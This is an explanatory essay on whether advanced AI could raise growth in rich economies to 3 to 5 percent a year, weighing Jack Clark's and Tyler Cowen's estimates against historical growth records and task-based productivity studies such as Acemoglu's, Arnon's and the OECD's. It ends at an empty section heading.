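# Could Advanced AI Lift Growth in Rich Economies to 3 to 5 Percent a Year, and What Would Follow?

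## What growth of 3 to 5 percent means

Economic growth is the yearly rise in how much a country produces, after inflation. In most rich countries it is now about 1 to 2.5 percent. Many people building advanced AI expect the technology to raise growth, but economists disagree with them, and with one another, about how much. Growth of 3 to 5 percent would be well above what official forecasters expect and far below the 20 or 30 percent a year that some AI researchers talk about.

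The 3 to 5 percent range comes from *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Cowen 2025), a podcast interview recorded in March 2025 with a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Clark for his best estimate of the US growth rate in ten years. Clark put current growth at 1 to 2 percent, which Cowen corrected to 2.2 percent. Clark then gave 3 percent as his bear case and 5 percent as his bull case, and said Cowen probably heard higher numbers from other people. Cowen replied that he heard 20 and 30 percent all the time and thought those numbers were absurd.

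Clark kept his estimate low for two reasons. He expected one part of the economy to grow extremely fast from a small base, while large, slow-moving sectors such as health care would adopt AI slowly. He also thought his colleagues underrated the difficulty of working in the physical world. Each time AI developers had tried to move from software into it, he said, they had met thousands of small problems that together proved crippling. His example was self-driving cars, which started very promisingly but then took a long time to reach any scale. He had also just read a paper on training human-like robot hands in which the best success rate was 60 percent, which he considered too low to trust a robot with his baby.

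Clark said his estimate would prove wrong if AI built and automated factories, so that physical capacity compounded at a surprisingly high rate. He offered no model behind the numbers, and later in the conversation he said he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again with 3 to 5 percent. He was more confident that AI would add something to growth. He put the chance that it adds nothing below 1 percent, since its use in coding was already valuable enough to matter even if all progress stopped. Reducing its contribution to zero would take something like the regulation that held back nuclear power, or a war over Taiwan.

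Cowen's best estimate was that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth, and his upper bound was 5 percent. The 5 percent is almost certainly total growth rather than the amount AI adds, since Cowen went straight on to ask Clark about "the 5 percent scenario". With a starting rate of 2.2 percent, Cowen's best estimate implies total growth of 2.7 percent, while Clark's range of 3 to 5 percent implies that AI adds 0.8 to 2.8 points. Cowen's best estimate is therefore only 0.3 points below the low end of Clark's range. Cowen chose this exchange as the excerpt for *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark*, the blog post announcing the episode.

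### Hours and productivity

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Its growth rate measures how fast the whole economy expands, and is the figure that matters for carrying public debt or paying for an army. Living standards follow growth per person, which is GDP growth minus population growth. The two rates can differ considerably. If a country's population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year while its GDP grows by 0.9 percent, its GDP per person grows by about 1.4 percent.

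Growth per hour worked is growth in labour productivity, and this is where AI mostly comes in. GDP is by definition the number of hours people work multiplied by output per hour. For small changes, growth rates of things multiplied together simply add up:

$$\text{GDP growth} \approx \text{growth in hours} + \text{growth in output per hour}$$

GDP equals hours worked times output per hour, so if hours grow by 0.5 percent and output per hour by 1.5 percent, GDP grows by about 2 percent. A country can grow faster only if more people work, each works longer, or an hour of work yields more. AI can therefore raise productivity without raising GDP if people respond by working less or if the workers it displaces find no other work.

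Growth in hours worked used to account for much of GDP growth. In the 1970s the potential US labour force, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, grew by around 2.5 to 3 percent a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026). At that rate, with average hours steady, GDP growth of 3 percent required at most half a percentage point of productivity growth. Labour force growth has mostly slowed since, so reaching 3 percent today would be much harder than it was then.

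### Current growth and official projections

The latest quarterly figure for US growth is within Clark's range, but quarterly rates vary widely. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which means that output rose by roughly 1.1 percent in three months and would grow by 4.3 percent if it kept that pace for a year. The rate was 2.2 percent the quarter before. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives rates of 0.1 percent for the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent for the second, and 0.2 percent for the fourth.

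Quarterly growth figures also change after publication. BEA first estimated growth of 3.4 percent for the third quarter of 2026, so a single revision changed the figure by nearly twice the extra growth Cowen expects from AI. Japan's government first reported an annualised fall of 0.1 percent for the same quarter, then revised it to a fall of 0.8 percent (Xinhua, *Japan's Q3 real GDP shrinks 0.8 pct in downward revision*, 2026). Claims about AI's effect on growth therefore have to be about averages over several years.

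Growth is steadier over whole years. On 4 December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast US growth of 2.5 percent in 2026, 2.4 percent in 2027 and 2.2 percent in 2028, according to the Chinese business press report *经合组织：美联储本月加息25个基点，明年初再加息，2028年或可适度下调利率* (冯, 2026). It expects productivity gains to keep US output growing solidly even as hiring slows. For the euro area it forecasts 1 percent in 2026, with the gap to the United States narrowing over the following two years, according to CFi.CN's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026). In March it forecast growth of 0.9 percent for the year in Japan, according to the news report *OECD Keeps 2026 Global Growth Forecast at 2.9 Pct*.

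The standard long-run baseline for US growth comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects growth of 2.2 percent in 2026 and an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. The slides for the same outlook, CBO (2026), show potential GDP, which is what the economy can produce without overheating, growing 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year after that. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, but it also expects the labour supply to grow slowly as the population ages. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, CBO's projections include a gain from AI of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

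The Trump administration is much more hopeful. AEI notes that the administration's long-run figure is 3.0 percent a year, the bottom of Clark's range. Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that early in 2026 officials were projecting 3 to 4 percent for that year. The OECD's figure of 2.5 percent suggests that growth will fall short of that projection.

### What 3, 4 or 5 percent would require

Subtracting growth in hours worked from each growth target gives the productivity growth it would require. The table assumes that hours grow slowly in the United States, stay flat in the euro area, and fall by half a percent a year in Japan, which has the oldest population of the three. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not forecasts.

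| | GDP growth, OECD forecast for 2026 | Assumed growth in hours | Productivity growth needed for 3% | for 4% | for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Euro area | 1.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Japan | 0.9% | −0.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Labour productivity in the G7 group of large rich democracies grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. Even the lowest productivity growth rate in the table is four and a half times that. The average overstates growth in some members and understates it in the United States, where output per hour has grown faster than in Europe since the mid-1990s. Under the table's assumption about hours, CBO's 1.8 percent implies US productivity growth of about 1.5 percent a year.

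The amount of growth each economy would have to add does not depend on the guess about hours. The United States would need 1.2 points more than CBO's long-run baseline to reach 3 percent, and 3.2 points more to reach 5. The euro area would need 2 and 4 points more than its 2026 rate, and Japan would need slightly more than that. Predicting 3 to 5 percent growth across rich economies is therefore considerably bolder than Clark's claim, which was about the United States alone. If AI added the same amount everywhere, lifting American growth to 3 percent could leave Europe and Japan near 2.

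AI would have to add about 1.3 percentage points in total for US growth to reach 3 percent, including the 0.1 points already in CBO's baseline. The OECD's most optimistic scenario for labour productivity, which assumes fast adoption and AI that becomes more capable, has the same figure. Most published estimates are lower.

### Why a point or two matters

The difference between 2 and 3 percent annual growth matters because growth compounds. An economy growing at rate $g$ doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years, or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. Doubling takes 35 years at 2 percent, about 23 at 3 percent, and about 14 at 5 percent. At 20 percent it takes less than 4, so rates that high belong in a different discussion. Over a working life of forty years, an economy grows to 2.2 times its original size at 2 percent a year and 7 times at 5 percent.

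Faster growth would add trillions of dollars to the US economy within a decade. The economy now produces about $32 trillion a year. In ten years, in today's prices, it would produce about $38 trillion at CBO's 1.8 percent growth rate, $43 trillion at 3 percent, and $52 trillion at 5 percent. Conversable Economist similarly estimates that an extra 1.3 points of growth would make the economy $416 billion larger after one year and at least $4.16 trillion larger after ten. The ten-year figure is deliberately rough, and including compounding and baseline growth brings the gap to about $5 trillion.

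### One-time gains and lasting ones

All this assumes that the higher growth rate lasts, which it might not. Suppose AI gives the economy a one-time 10 percent increase in productivity, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth then runs about a percentage point higher for ten years before returning to its old rate. Output stays 10 percent above its old path permanently, which economists call a level effect. In a growth effect, the extra point of growth continues because AI keeps improving or keeps speeding up the discovery of new methods. The two look the same in the data for the first ten years. After thirty years, output is still 10 percent above its old path under the level effect, but 34 percent above it under the growth effect.

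A level effect could still produce Clark's growth rates for a while. To hold US growth at 3 percent instead of 1.8 percent for a decade, AI would have to leave the economy about 12 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. For growth of 5 percent, it would have to leave the economy about 36 percent larger. But Clark was talking about the growth rate around 2035, so a boom that ended in 2033 would not count, even if it left the country much richer.

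Telling the two apart is hard partly because output per hour can rise for quite different reasons. Workers may have more capital to work with, meaning machines, buildings and software, or the same workers with the same capital may get more done. Total factor productivity, or TFP, measures the second of these. It is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, and it is the usual gauge of technical progress. In symbols,

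$$p = a + \alpha\,(k - h)$$

where $p$ is growth in output per hour, $a$ is TFP growth, $k$ and $h$ are growth in capital and in hours, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, usually about a third. A wave of data-centre building raises $k$, and with it productivity, even if TFP stands still. That cannot go on for ever: each further addition to capital yields less than the last unless technology improves too.

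Some studies of AI estimate its effect on total factor productivity (TFP) and others its effect on labour productivity, so their numbers are not interchangeable. If TFP growth rises by one percentage point, firms invest more, and once capital has caught up, labour productivity growth is about 1.5 points higher. For simplicity, the scenarios in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) leave out this extra investment and assume that TFP gains raise output one for one. According to the World Bank, most US-based studies of AI assume a one-time boost that unfolds over about a decade, with estimates ranging from 0.07 to about 1 point a year.

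## How often rich economies have grown this fast

Rich economies have averaged 3 percent growth for a decade or more many times, though much less often since 1973. They have almost never averaged 5 percent. Most of the fast growers either had quickly rising populations or were catching up with the United States from far behind. Populations now grow slowly, and the United States has no more advanced economy to copy. Its output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate much for long.

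### The record since 1950

The standard figures for long-run growth come from the British economist Angus Maddison. In *The World Economy* (2001), he estimated that world output rose nearly 300-fold over the last thousand years, as population grew 22-fold and output per person about 13-fold.

Maddison's later estimates give GDP per person in 1950, 1973, 1989 and 2008 for sixteen of today's rich countries: the United States, Japan, Britain and thirteen others in Western Europe. Each country therefore has one period before 1973 and two after it, and the table counts how many of these periods reached each growth rate. The main cutoff counts a country as rich if its GDP per person was at least half the American level at the start of the period. The other rows use different cutoffs.

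The total GDP columns add in population growth. From 1950 to 1973, according to *The World Economy*, population growth in continental Western Europe ranged from 0.4 percent a year in Austria to 1.4 percent in Switzerland. It was about 0.5 percent in Britain and 1.5 percent in the United States. The totals after 1973 are approximate because the population figures cover slightly different years.

| Period and income cutoff | Per person: 3% or more | 4% or more | 5% or more | Total GDP: 3% or more | 4% or more | 5% or more |
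|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73, no cutoff | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 1950–73, half of US income | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| 1950–73, two-thirds of US income | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1973–2008, half of US income | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 5 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| 1973–2008, two-thirds of US income | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

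Before 1973, the share of countries that grew this fast depends heavily on the income cutoff used to define a rich country. With no cutoff, half the countries averaged growth of at least 4 percent a year per person. Among those that already had at least half the American income per person, only France did. Among those with at least two-thirds, only Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland reached 3 percent, at 3.1 percent each.

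The cutoff hardly matters after 1973. No country in the group averaged 3 percent growth per person a year in either period, although Norway, with its new oil, fell short by less than a hundredth of a percentage point between 1973 and 1989. Total growth reached 3 percent in five cases, which were Norway, Japan, Finland and the United States up to 1989 and Spain after 1989. Newer estimates from the Maddison Project, the group of scholars who continue this work, run to 2018 and show the same pattern. Among thirteen countries that were rich in 1995, Australia grew fastest, at 2.1 percent per person.

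These periods last 16 to 23 years, so their averages can hide shorter booms. The Tax Policy Center's *How Ambitious is Pawlenty's Growth Goal?*, a response to a presidential candidate who had promised 5 percent growth, examines every ten-year stretch in the United States since 1947. Only the one from mid-1958 to mid-1968 averaged 5 percent. It began just after a recession, which raises the average. The population was also growing by about 1.4 percent a year, so growth per person was roughly 3.5 percent. No ten-year stretch has averaged 4 percent since around 1970. In annual data that go back further, every decade ending between 1941 and 1951 averaged at least 5 percent, but those decades include both the recovery from the Great Depression and a world war.

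Single years of fast growth are much more common. Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, defended a 4 percent growth target by pointing out that the United States had reached it 27 times since the Second World War. The budget watchdog CRFB confirmed the count in *Is Sustained 4 Percent Annual Real Growth Achievable?*, but found that the longest unbroken run was five years, in the 1960s. The last of the 27 years was 2000. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, growth has since exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, because of the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, because of the recovery from the pandemic.

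### Population, catch-up and the frontier

American growth per person can serve as a rough measure of frontier growth, with any growth beyond that rate in another country counted as catch-up. Catch-up then also includes rebuilding after a war and any distortions in the accounts, but the split still shows how little of the fastest growth happened at the frontier. In the next table, the figures for 1950 to 1973 are Maddison's, and the later ones come from Science and Engineering Indicators' *Real per capita GDP growth rates, by selected region/country/economy*, part of a US government statistical series.

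| | Growth per person | US growth per person, same years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1950–73 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| Germany, 1950–73 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Japan, 1950–73 | 8.1% | 2.5% | 5.6 |
| South Korea, 1985–95 | 7.8% | 1.7% | 6.1 |
| South Korea, 1995–2005 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| Taiwan, 1985–95 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 3.4 |
| Taiwan, 1995–2005 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| Singapore, 1985–95 | 5.7% | 1.7% | 4.0 |
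| Singapore, 1995–2005 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6 |
| Ireland, 1985–95 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.8 |
| Ireland, 1995–2005 | 6.6% | 2.2% | 4.4 |

(Differences are in percentage points, and some look slightly off because of rounding.)

Western Europe and Japan had unusual room to grow in 1950. The war had destroyed factories, railways and housing, but the skills to run a modern economy had survived, so each new machine added a lot to output. European and Japanese firms could copy better methods already in use in America, and millions of farm workers could move into more productive jobs. Western Europe's output per person rose from 48 percent of the American level in 1950 to 68 percent in 1973, and Japan's rose from 20 to 69 percent.

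Then the catching up mostly stopped. In 2008 Western Europe was still at about 70 percent of the American level, and Japan had slipped to 73 percent from 78 in 1989. Both could still close the gap. If Europe went from 70 to 85 percent over twenty years, its annual growth would be about a percentage point higher without any new technology. But the gap has lasted for half a century, through the spread of the personal computer and the internet.

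South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore slowed down as they became rich. Korean output per person grew by 7 percent a year from 1965 to 1992, according to the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. By 1995 it had reached 48 percent of the American level, and over the next 23 years it grew by an average of 3.0 percent a year. Korea therefore just misses the main cutoff used above, but with a cutoff of 45 percent it would count as a rich country that sustained 3 percent growth per person for more than two decades. Total output grew faster than output per person because populations also grew. After 1995, population growth was below 1 percent a year in Korea and Taiwan but closer to 2 percent in Singapore, which takes in many foreign workers.

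Ireland is the only country in the table whose growth sped up, and its figures are the hardest to interpret. Part of the growth was real, as foreign companies built factories and offices there and many more people found work. But multinationals also book profits in Ireland that they earned elsewhere, and those profits count towards Irish GDP even though little of the money reaches Irish residents. The problem became obvious in 2015, when companies moved intellectual property into the country and GDP jumped by about a quarter. Ireland's statistics office now publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of this distortion. Irish GDP is therefore poor evidence that a rich economy can grow by 5 percent or more a year.

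The closest thing to a precedent for AI is the American revival that began around 1995. EconoFact, a website where economists explain policy questions, attributes the fast productivity growth from then until about 2004 to the internet and related technologies. Growth per person rose from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before 1995 to 2.2 percent in the decade after. The population was growing by about 1 percent a year, so total growth came to a little over 3 percent, which is Clark's bear case. With population growth of 0.3 percent, the same growth per person would produce total growth of only about 2.5 percent.

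*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in American private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year after that. The slowdown was worse in manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure and TFP growth fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. Some economists suspect that official statistics miss the value of free online services, but that is unlikely to explain the slowdown in manufacturing.

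### How long booms last

Fast growth usually fades. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth per person from one decade to the next in up to 142 countries. A country that grew one percentage point faster than others in one decade grew, on average, only about 0.3 points faster in the next, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the decade. Past growth explained at most 13 percent of the differences between countries in later growth.

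The average growth rate in their data is 2 percent, so the best simple forecast for a country now growing at rate $g$ is

$$\text{growth in the next decade} \approx 2 + 0.3\,(g - 2)$$

A country growing at 5 percent per person should expect about 2.9 percent in the following decade. Booms lasted somewhat longer than slumps. The coefficient for countries growing faster than average was 0.44, which would raise the forecast to 3.3 percent.

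This evidence bears on whether a boom would last, but little on whether AI could start one. Most of the countries in the sample were also poor, and poor countries have much more erratic growth. Pritchett and Summers note that growth in the leading economies has been very stable. Projecting Denmark's growth rate from 1890 to 1916 forward to 2010 would have missed actual income per person by just over 1 percent. They add that the stability is partly circular, since a country counts as leading today because it kept growing. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 but is not now cited as an example of steady growth.

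Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, turned the record into a forecast with explicit odds. Their model covers GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and filters out ups and downs shorter than about 15 years. It splits each country's path into two parts:

$$y_{i,t} = f_t + c_{i,t}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of GDP per person in country $i$ and year $t$, $f_t$ is a worldwide trend that follows the average of the rich countries, and $c_{i,t}$ is the country's distance from that trend. The trend's growth rate can drift over time, and the central forecast for it is 1.9 percent a year over the next century.

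For the United States, the model gives a 67 percent chance that growth per person averages between 0.6 and 2.7 percent a year over fifty years. Over a hundred years, the range is 0.7 to 2.6 percent. The 90 percent intervals for the countries in the sample are typically about 5 percentage points wide.

If the US population grows by 0.3 percent a year, total growth of 3 percent means growth per person of 2.7 percent, the top of the fifty-year range. That range is a 67 percent interval, so the forecast, which relies only on historical data and predates ChatGPT, leaves about one chance in six of faster growth. Total growth of 5 percent would need 4.7 percent per person. A normal curve fitted to the same range puts the odds of that at a few in a thousand, although the true distribution probably has fatter tails. The odds should also be somewhat higher for a single decade than for fifty years,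 since averages over shorter periods vary more.

The width of these ranges depends partly on an assumption about how much the long-run growth rate drifts. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data barely changed their initial estimate of this drift. When they allowed for more drift, the range widened and the central forecast fell, because the model then gave more weight to the recent slowdown in rich countries.

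### Why electricity and computers did not raise the trend

American output per person has stayed very close to a line rising by 2 percent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's list of new technologies from this period: electric light, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Many of these were general-purpose technologies, which change how work is done across the whole economy, but none changed the long-run growth rate.

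One explanation is that they did raise growth, but only enough to replace older sources that were running out. Jones breaks down the 2 percent growth in American output per person since the 1950s roughly as follows:

- Rising education contributed 0.5 points. The average worker gained almost a year of schooling per decade, and each year raised productivity by about 6 percent.
- A larger share of the population in work contributed 0.2 points.
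- TFP contributed 1.3 points. About 0.7 of this came from devoting a growing share of resources to research, 0.3 from better use of people's talents, and 0.3 from population growth, which increases the number of people who can come up with ideas.

Most of these sources of growth cannot last. Schooling has nearly stopped rising, and a country cannot keep increasing the share of its workers who do research. Jones estimates that only the 0.3 points from population growth are permanent, and population growth is slowing. On this view, growth stayed near 2 percent because a new technology arrived every few decades while schooling and research increased. AI could therefore add half a point to growth without raising the measured rate, if the end of rising education took half a point away.

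Estimates of AI's effect on growth are usually added to a baseline, so 3 percent becomes harder to reach if the baseline falls. CBO's baseline already assumes fairly slow total growth of 1.8 percent a year, but Jones's accounting is consistent with an even lower rate.

How much a productivity gain raises total output also depends on the size of the sector it affects. Desktop computers are now about 100 million times as powerful as in the 1970s, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), yet people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist points out that software accounts for only about 2 percent of the American economy, so making all of it free would help but could not transform total output. Farming became so productive that it is now a tiny part of rich economies, and the economics writer Harford (2025) argues in *If AI lifts off, will living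 standards follow?* that doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP.

New technologies also take time to spread. According to the World Bank, electrification added about 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in Europe, but only after decades of firms redesigning their factories and building the infrastructure. Information technology spread faster and added about 0.5 points. Each figure covers twelve years, so they describe long booms rather than permanently faster growth.

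Electricity added 0.9 points to TFP growth in Europe. After allowing for the extra investment that higher TFP brings, that becomes about 1.3 points of labour productivity growth, almost exactly what AI would have to add for the United States to reach 3 percent. Information technology's 0.5 points would raise US growth only to about 2.5 percent. To reach the bottom of Clark's range by 2035, AI would therefore have to add as much to growth as electricity did in Europe, and start doing so much sooner after its invention.

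Reaching 5 percent would take about 2.2 points of extra TFP growth, well over twice the contribution of electricity. The World Bank's most optimistic scenario comes close. In it, the Bank assumes, rather than estimates, that AI brings a repeat of the strongest decade of productivity growth seen in any economy, which would raise global TFP growth from 0.8 to 2.7 percent a year.

### Does the record apply to AI?

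The historical record is strong evidence against 5 percent growth and much weaker evidence against 3 percent. American labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). If hours worked grow by 0.3 percent a year, a return to the earlier rate would bring total growth to 2.6 percent. Reaching 3 percent would take another 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth, but reaching 5 percent would require productivity to grow at about double the 2.3 percent rate. In the euro area and Japan, even 3 percent would require productivity to grow at a rate that rich countries have sustained mainly while rebuilding or catching up.

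One reply is that 150 years is too short a record, because growth was far slower before then. The economist Brad DeLong estimates in *The Reality of Economic Growth* that output per person worldwide grew about 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1800, 1 percent in the nineteenth century and 2 percent in the twentieth. Maddison found that growth per person in Western Europe rose from about 0.2 percent a year before 1820 to 0.9 percent in the following fifty years, and then roughly doubled. A forecaster in 1800 who relied on the previous three centuries would have thought 2 percent growth implausible.

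The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* takes this reasoning much further. It argues that world growth has already risen about tenfold, from roughly 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so a second tenfold rise, to 30 percent, would have a precedent.

I̶t̶ depends a great deal on the starting point.

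## Estimates built up from the tasks AI can do

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth start from the tasks that make up people's jobs rather than from the historical record. They estimate how much AI saves on each task and add up the savings. For the United States, the results range from less than 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. American growth would reach 3 percent only under the most optimistic estimates, and growth in Germany, Italy or Japan would not reach it under any of the estimates for those countries. The economists mostly use the same formula, so they disagree mainly about the numbers to put into it.

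### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs, and AI makes it 25 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce the same output for 0.5 percent less, so its total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by about 0.5 percent. For many tasks at once, the gain is a sum:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i\, c_i$$

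Here $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of total costs, and $c_i$ is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of that task.

This leaves out how firms respond when bookkeeping gets cheaper. They will do more of it and less of whatever it can replace. Hulten showed that these responses add little to the gain when the savings are small. A firm that already produces as cheaply as it can gains almost nothing by shifting a little spending from one task to another, so the direct saving is nearly the whole gain. The theorem assumes competitive markets, and it becomes less accurate for large savings, which change the cost shares themselves.

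The MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. His version multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{exposed tasks} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{labour saving} \times \text{labour's share of costs}$$

Exposed tasks are those that AI could do or greatly speed up, and they are measured as a share of GDP. Exposure ratings usually come from a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task a language model could handle. They took the tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses these ratings. It counts 75.5 percent of the work in office support jobs as exposed, compared with 23 percent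 of the work of healthcare practitioners and 9 percent in construction.

Firms will not automate every task they could. Acemoglu and Arnon both assume that automation will be profitable for 23 percent of exposed tasks. That number comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may have to build a custom system for one narrow job. Trying a chatbot costs far less, so 23 percent is probably too low for language models.

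The estimate of labour saving comes mostly from trials that compare workers with and without an AI tool. In the trials Arnon lists, customer service agents completed 14 percent more tasks, writers worked 40 percent faster with ChatGPT, and programmers worked 56 percent faster with a coding assistant. The calculation includes the last factor, labour's share of costs, because a firm that saves its workers' time still pays for the office and the equipment.

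Multiplying the four numbers gives the total gain once AI has spread. Dividing that gain by the number of years the spread takes, usually ten, gives the extra growth per year.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool for trying out different assumptions, lists Acemoglu's inputs. He takes 20 percent of GDP as exposed, 23 percent of that as worth automating, a labour saving of 27 percent, and a labour share of 53.5 percent:

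$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

TFP therefore rises by 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu's April 2024 draft put the ten-year rise at 0.71 percent, which the formula gives when the labour share is 57 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the blog that Cowen co-writes, warned readers not to mistake this for 0.71 points a year, though it considered that annual figure plausible. Acemoglu thought 0.71 percent over ten years was too high, because many of the tasks AI has yet to take on depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for it to learn from. Allowing for these tasks brought the draft's estimate below 0.55 percent.

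Better AI tools would not raise this estimate much if they only did the same tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI would affect tasks accounting for 4.6 percent of GDP. If AI did all of those tasks with no human labour, TFP would rise by only 2.5 percent over the decade.

In 2024, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and got an estimate ten times as large as his. Replacing his inputs with theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

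| Change to the inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% |
| Exposed tasks 60% instead of 20% | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating 50% instead of 23% | 4.3% |
| Labour saving 40% instead of 27% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share 57% instead of 53.5% | 6.8% |

Exposure matters most, and Acemoglu's number for it is probably too low. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and, for convenience, scored them 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent have a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do half of the task. He left the whole category out because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon includes these tasks and gives them a weight of 70 percent. He also gives more weight to the next category up, and estimates that 40 percent of GDP is exposed.

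Arnon's reading seems better because it follows the original definitions. But using it only doubles Acemoglu's result, to about 1.3 percent over ten years. The result would come close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate only if AI were also worth using for many more of the exposed tasks and saved more on each.

### How quickly firms adopt AI

Arnon estimates that AI will raise TFP in the United States by 1.5 percent by 2035. He assumes that the labour saving grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and he bases the speed of adoption on that of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Within about ten years, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using each of these technologies. He projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 points in 2032, then fall to about 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s.

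OECD economists find larger gains. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI will raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points over ten years, depending on the country and on how fast firms adopt it. For the United States, the range is 0.4 to 1.3 points. *Miracle or Myth*, an earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimated 0.4 to 0.9 points for the United States.

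Filippucci and colleagues' estimate differs from Arnon's partly because they measure labour productivity, which rises about one and a half times as much as TFP. They also treat the time saved as a saving on all costs, since a worker who finishes sooner uses the desk and the computer for less time. They therefore do not multiply by labour's share, and this alone nearly doubles the result. Their saving per task is 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's.

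They replace the share of tasks worth automating with the share of firms that will have AI in their core business by 2034. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few firms are left to adopt. It follows the spread of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one. In the United States, adoption reaches 30 percent in the slow scenario and about 60 percent in the fast one. The medium and fast scenarios also assume more capable AI, with extra software built around the language model.

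A rough calculation reproduces the top of the range. If half of all tasks are exposed to AI, 60 percent of firms adopt it and each task costs 30 percent less, TFP rises by 9 percent over ten years. That is about 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or about 1.3 points of labour productivity growth.

Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimate that AI could automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in rich countries. In 2023 they estimated that widespread adoption over ten years could raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Yet they expect AI to add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034, and 0.3 points on average in other rich countries.

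They give two reasons for the gap. Their ordinary growth forecasts already assume a steady flow of new technology, most of it recently from computing, so adding all of AI's contribution to them would count some progress twice. Productivity growth from other sources has also been slowing. Both reasons apply to every estimate here and fit the record of electricity and computers. How much to deduct is a matter of judgement, though, and almost three quarters is a lot.

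Goldman Sachs expected AI to start having a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027. In November 2026 it forecast 2.4 percent growth for 2027, with AI as the main driver of business investment, according to Eastmoney's *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026).

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

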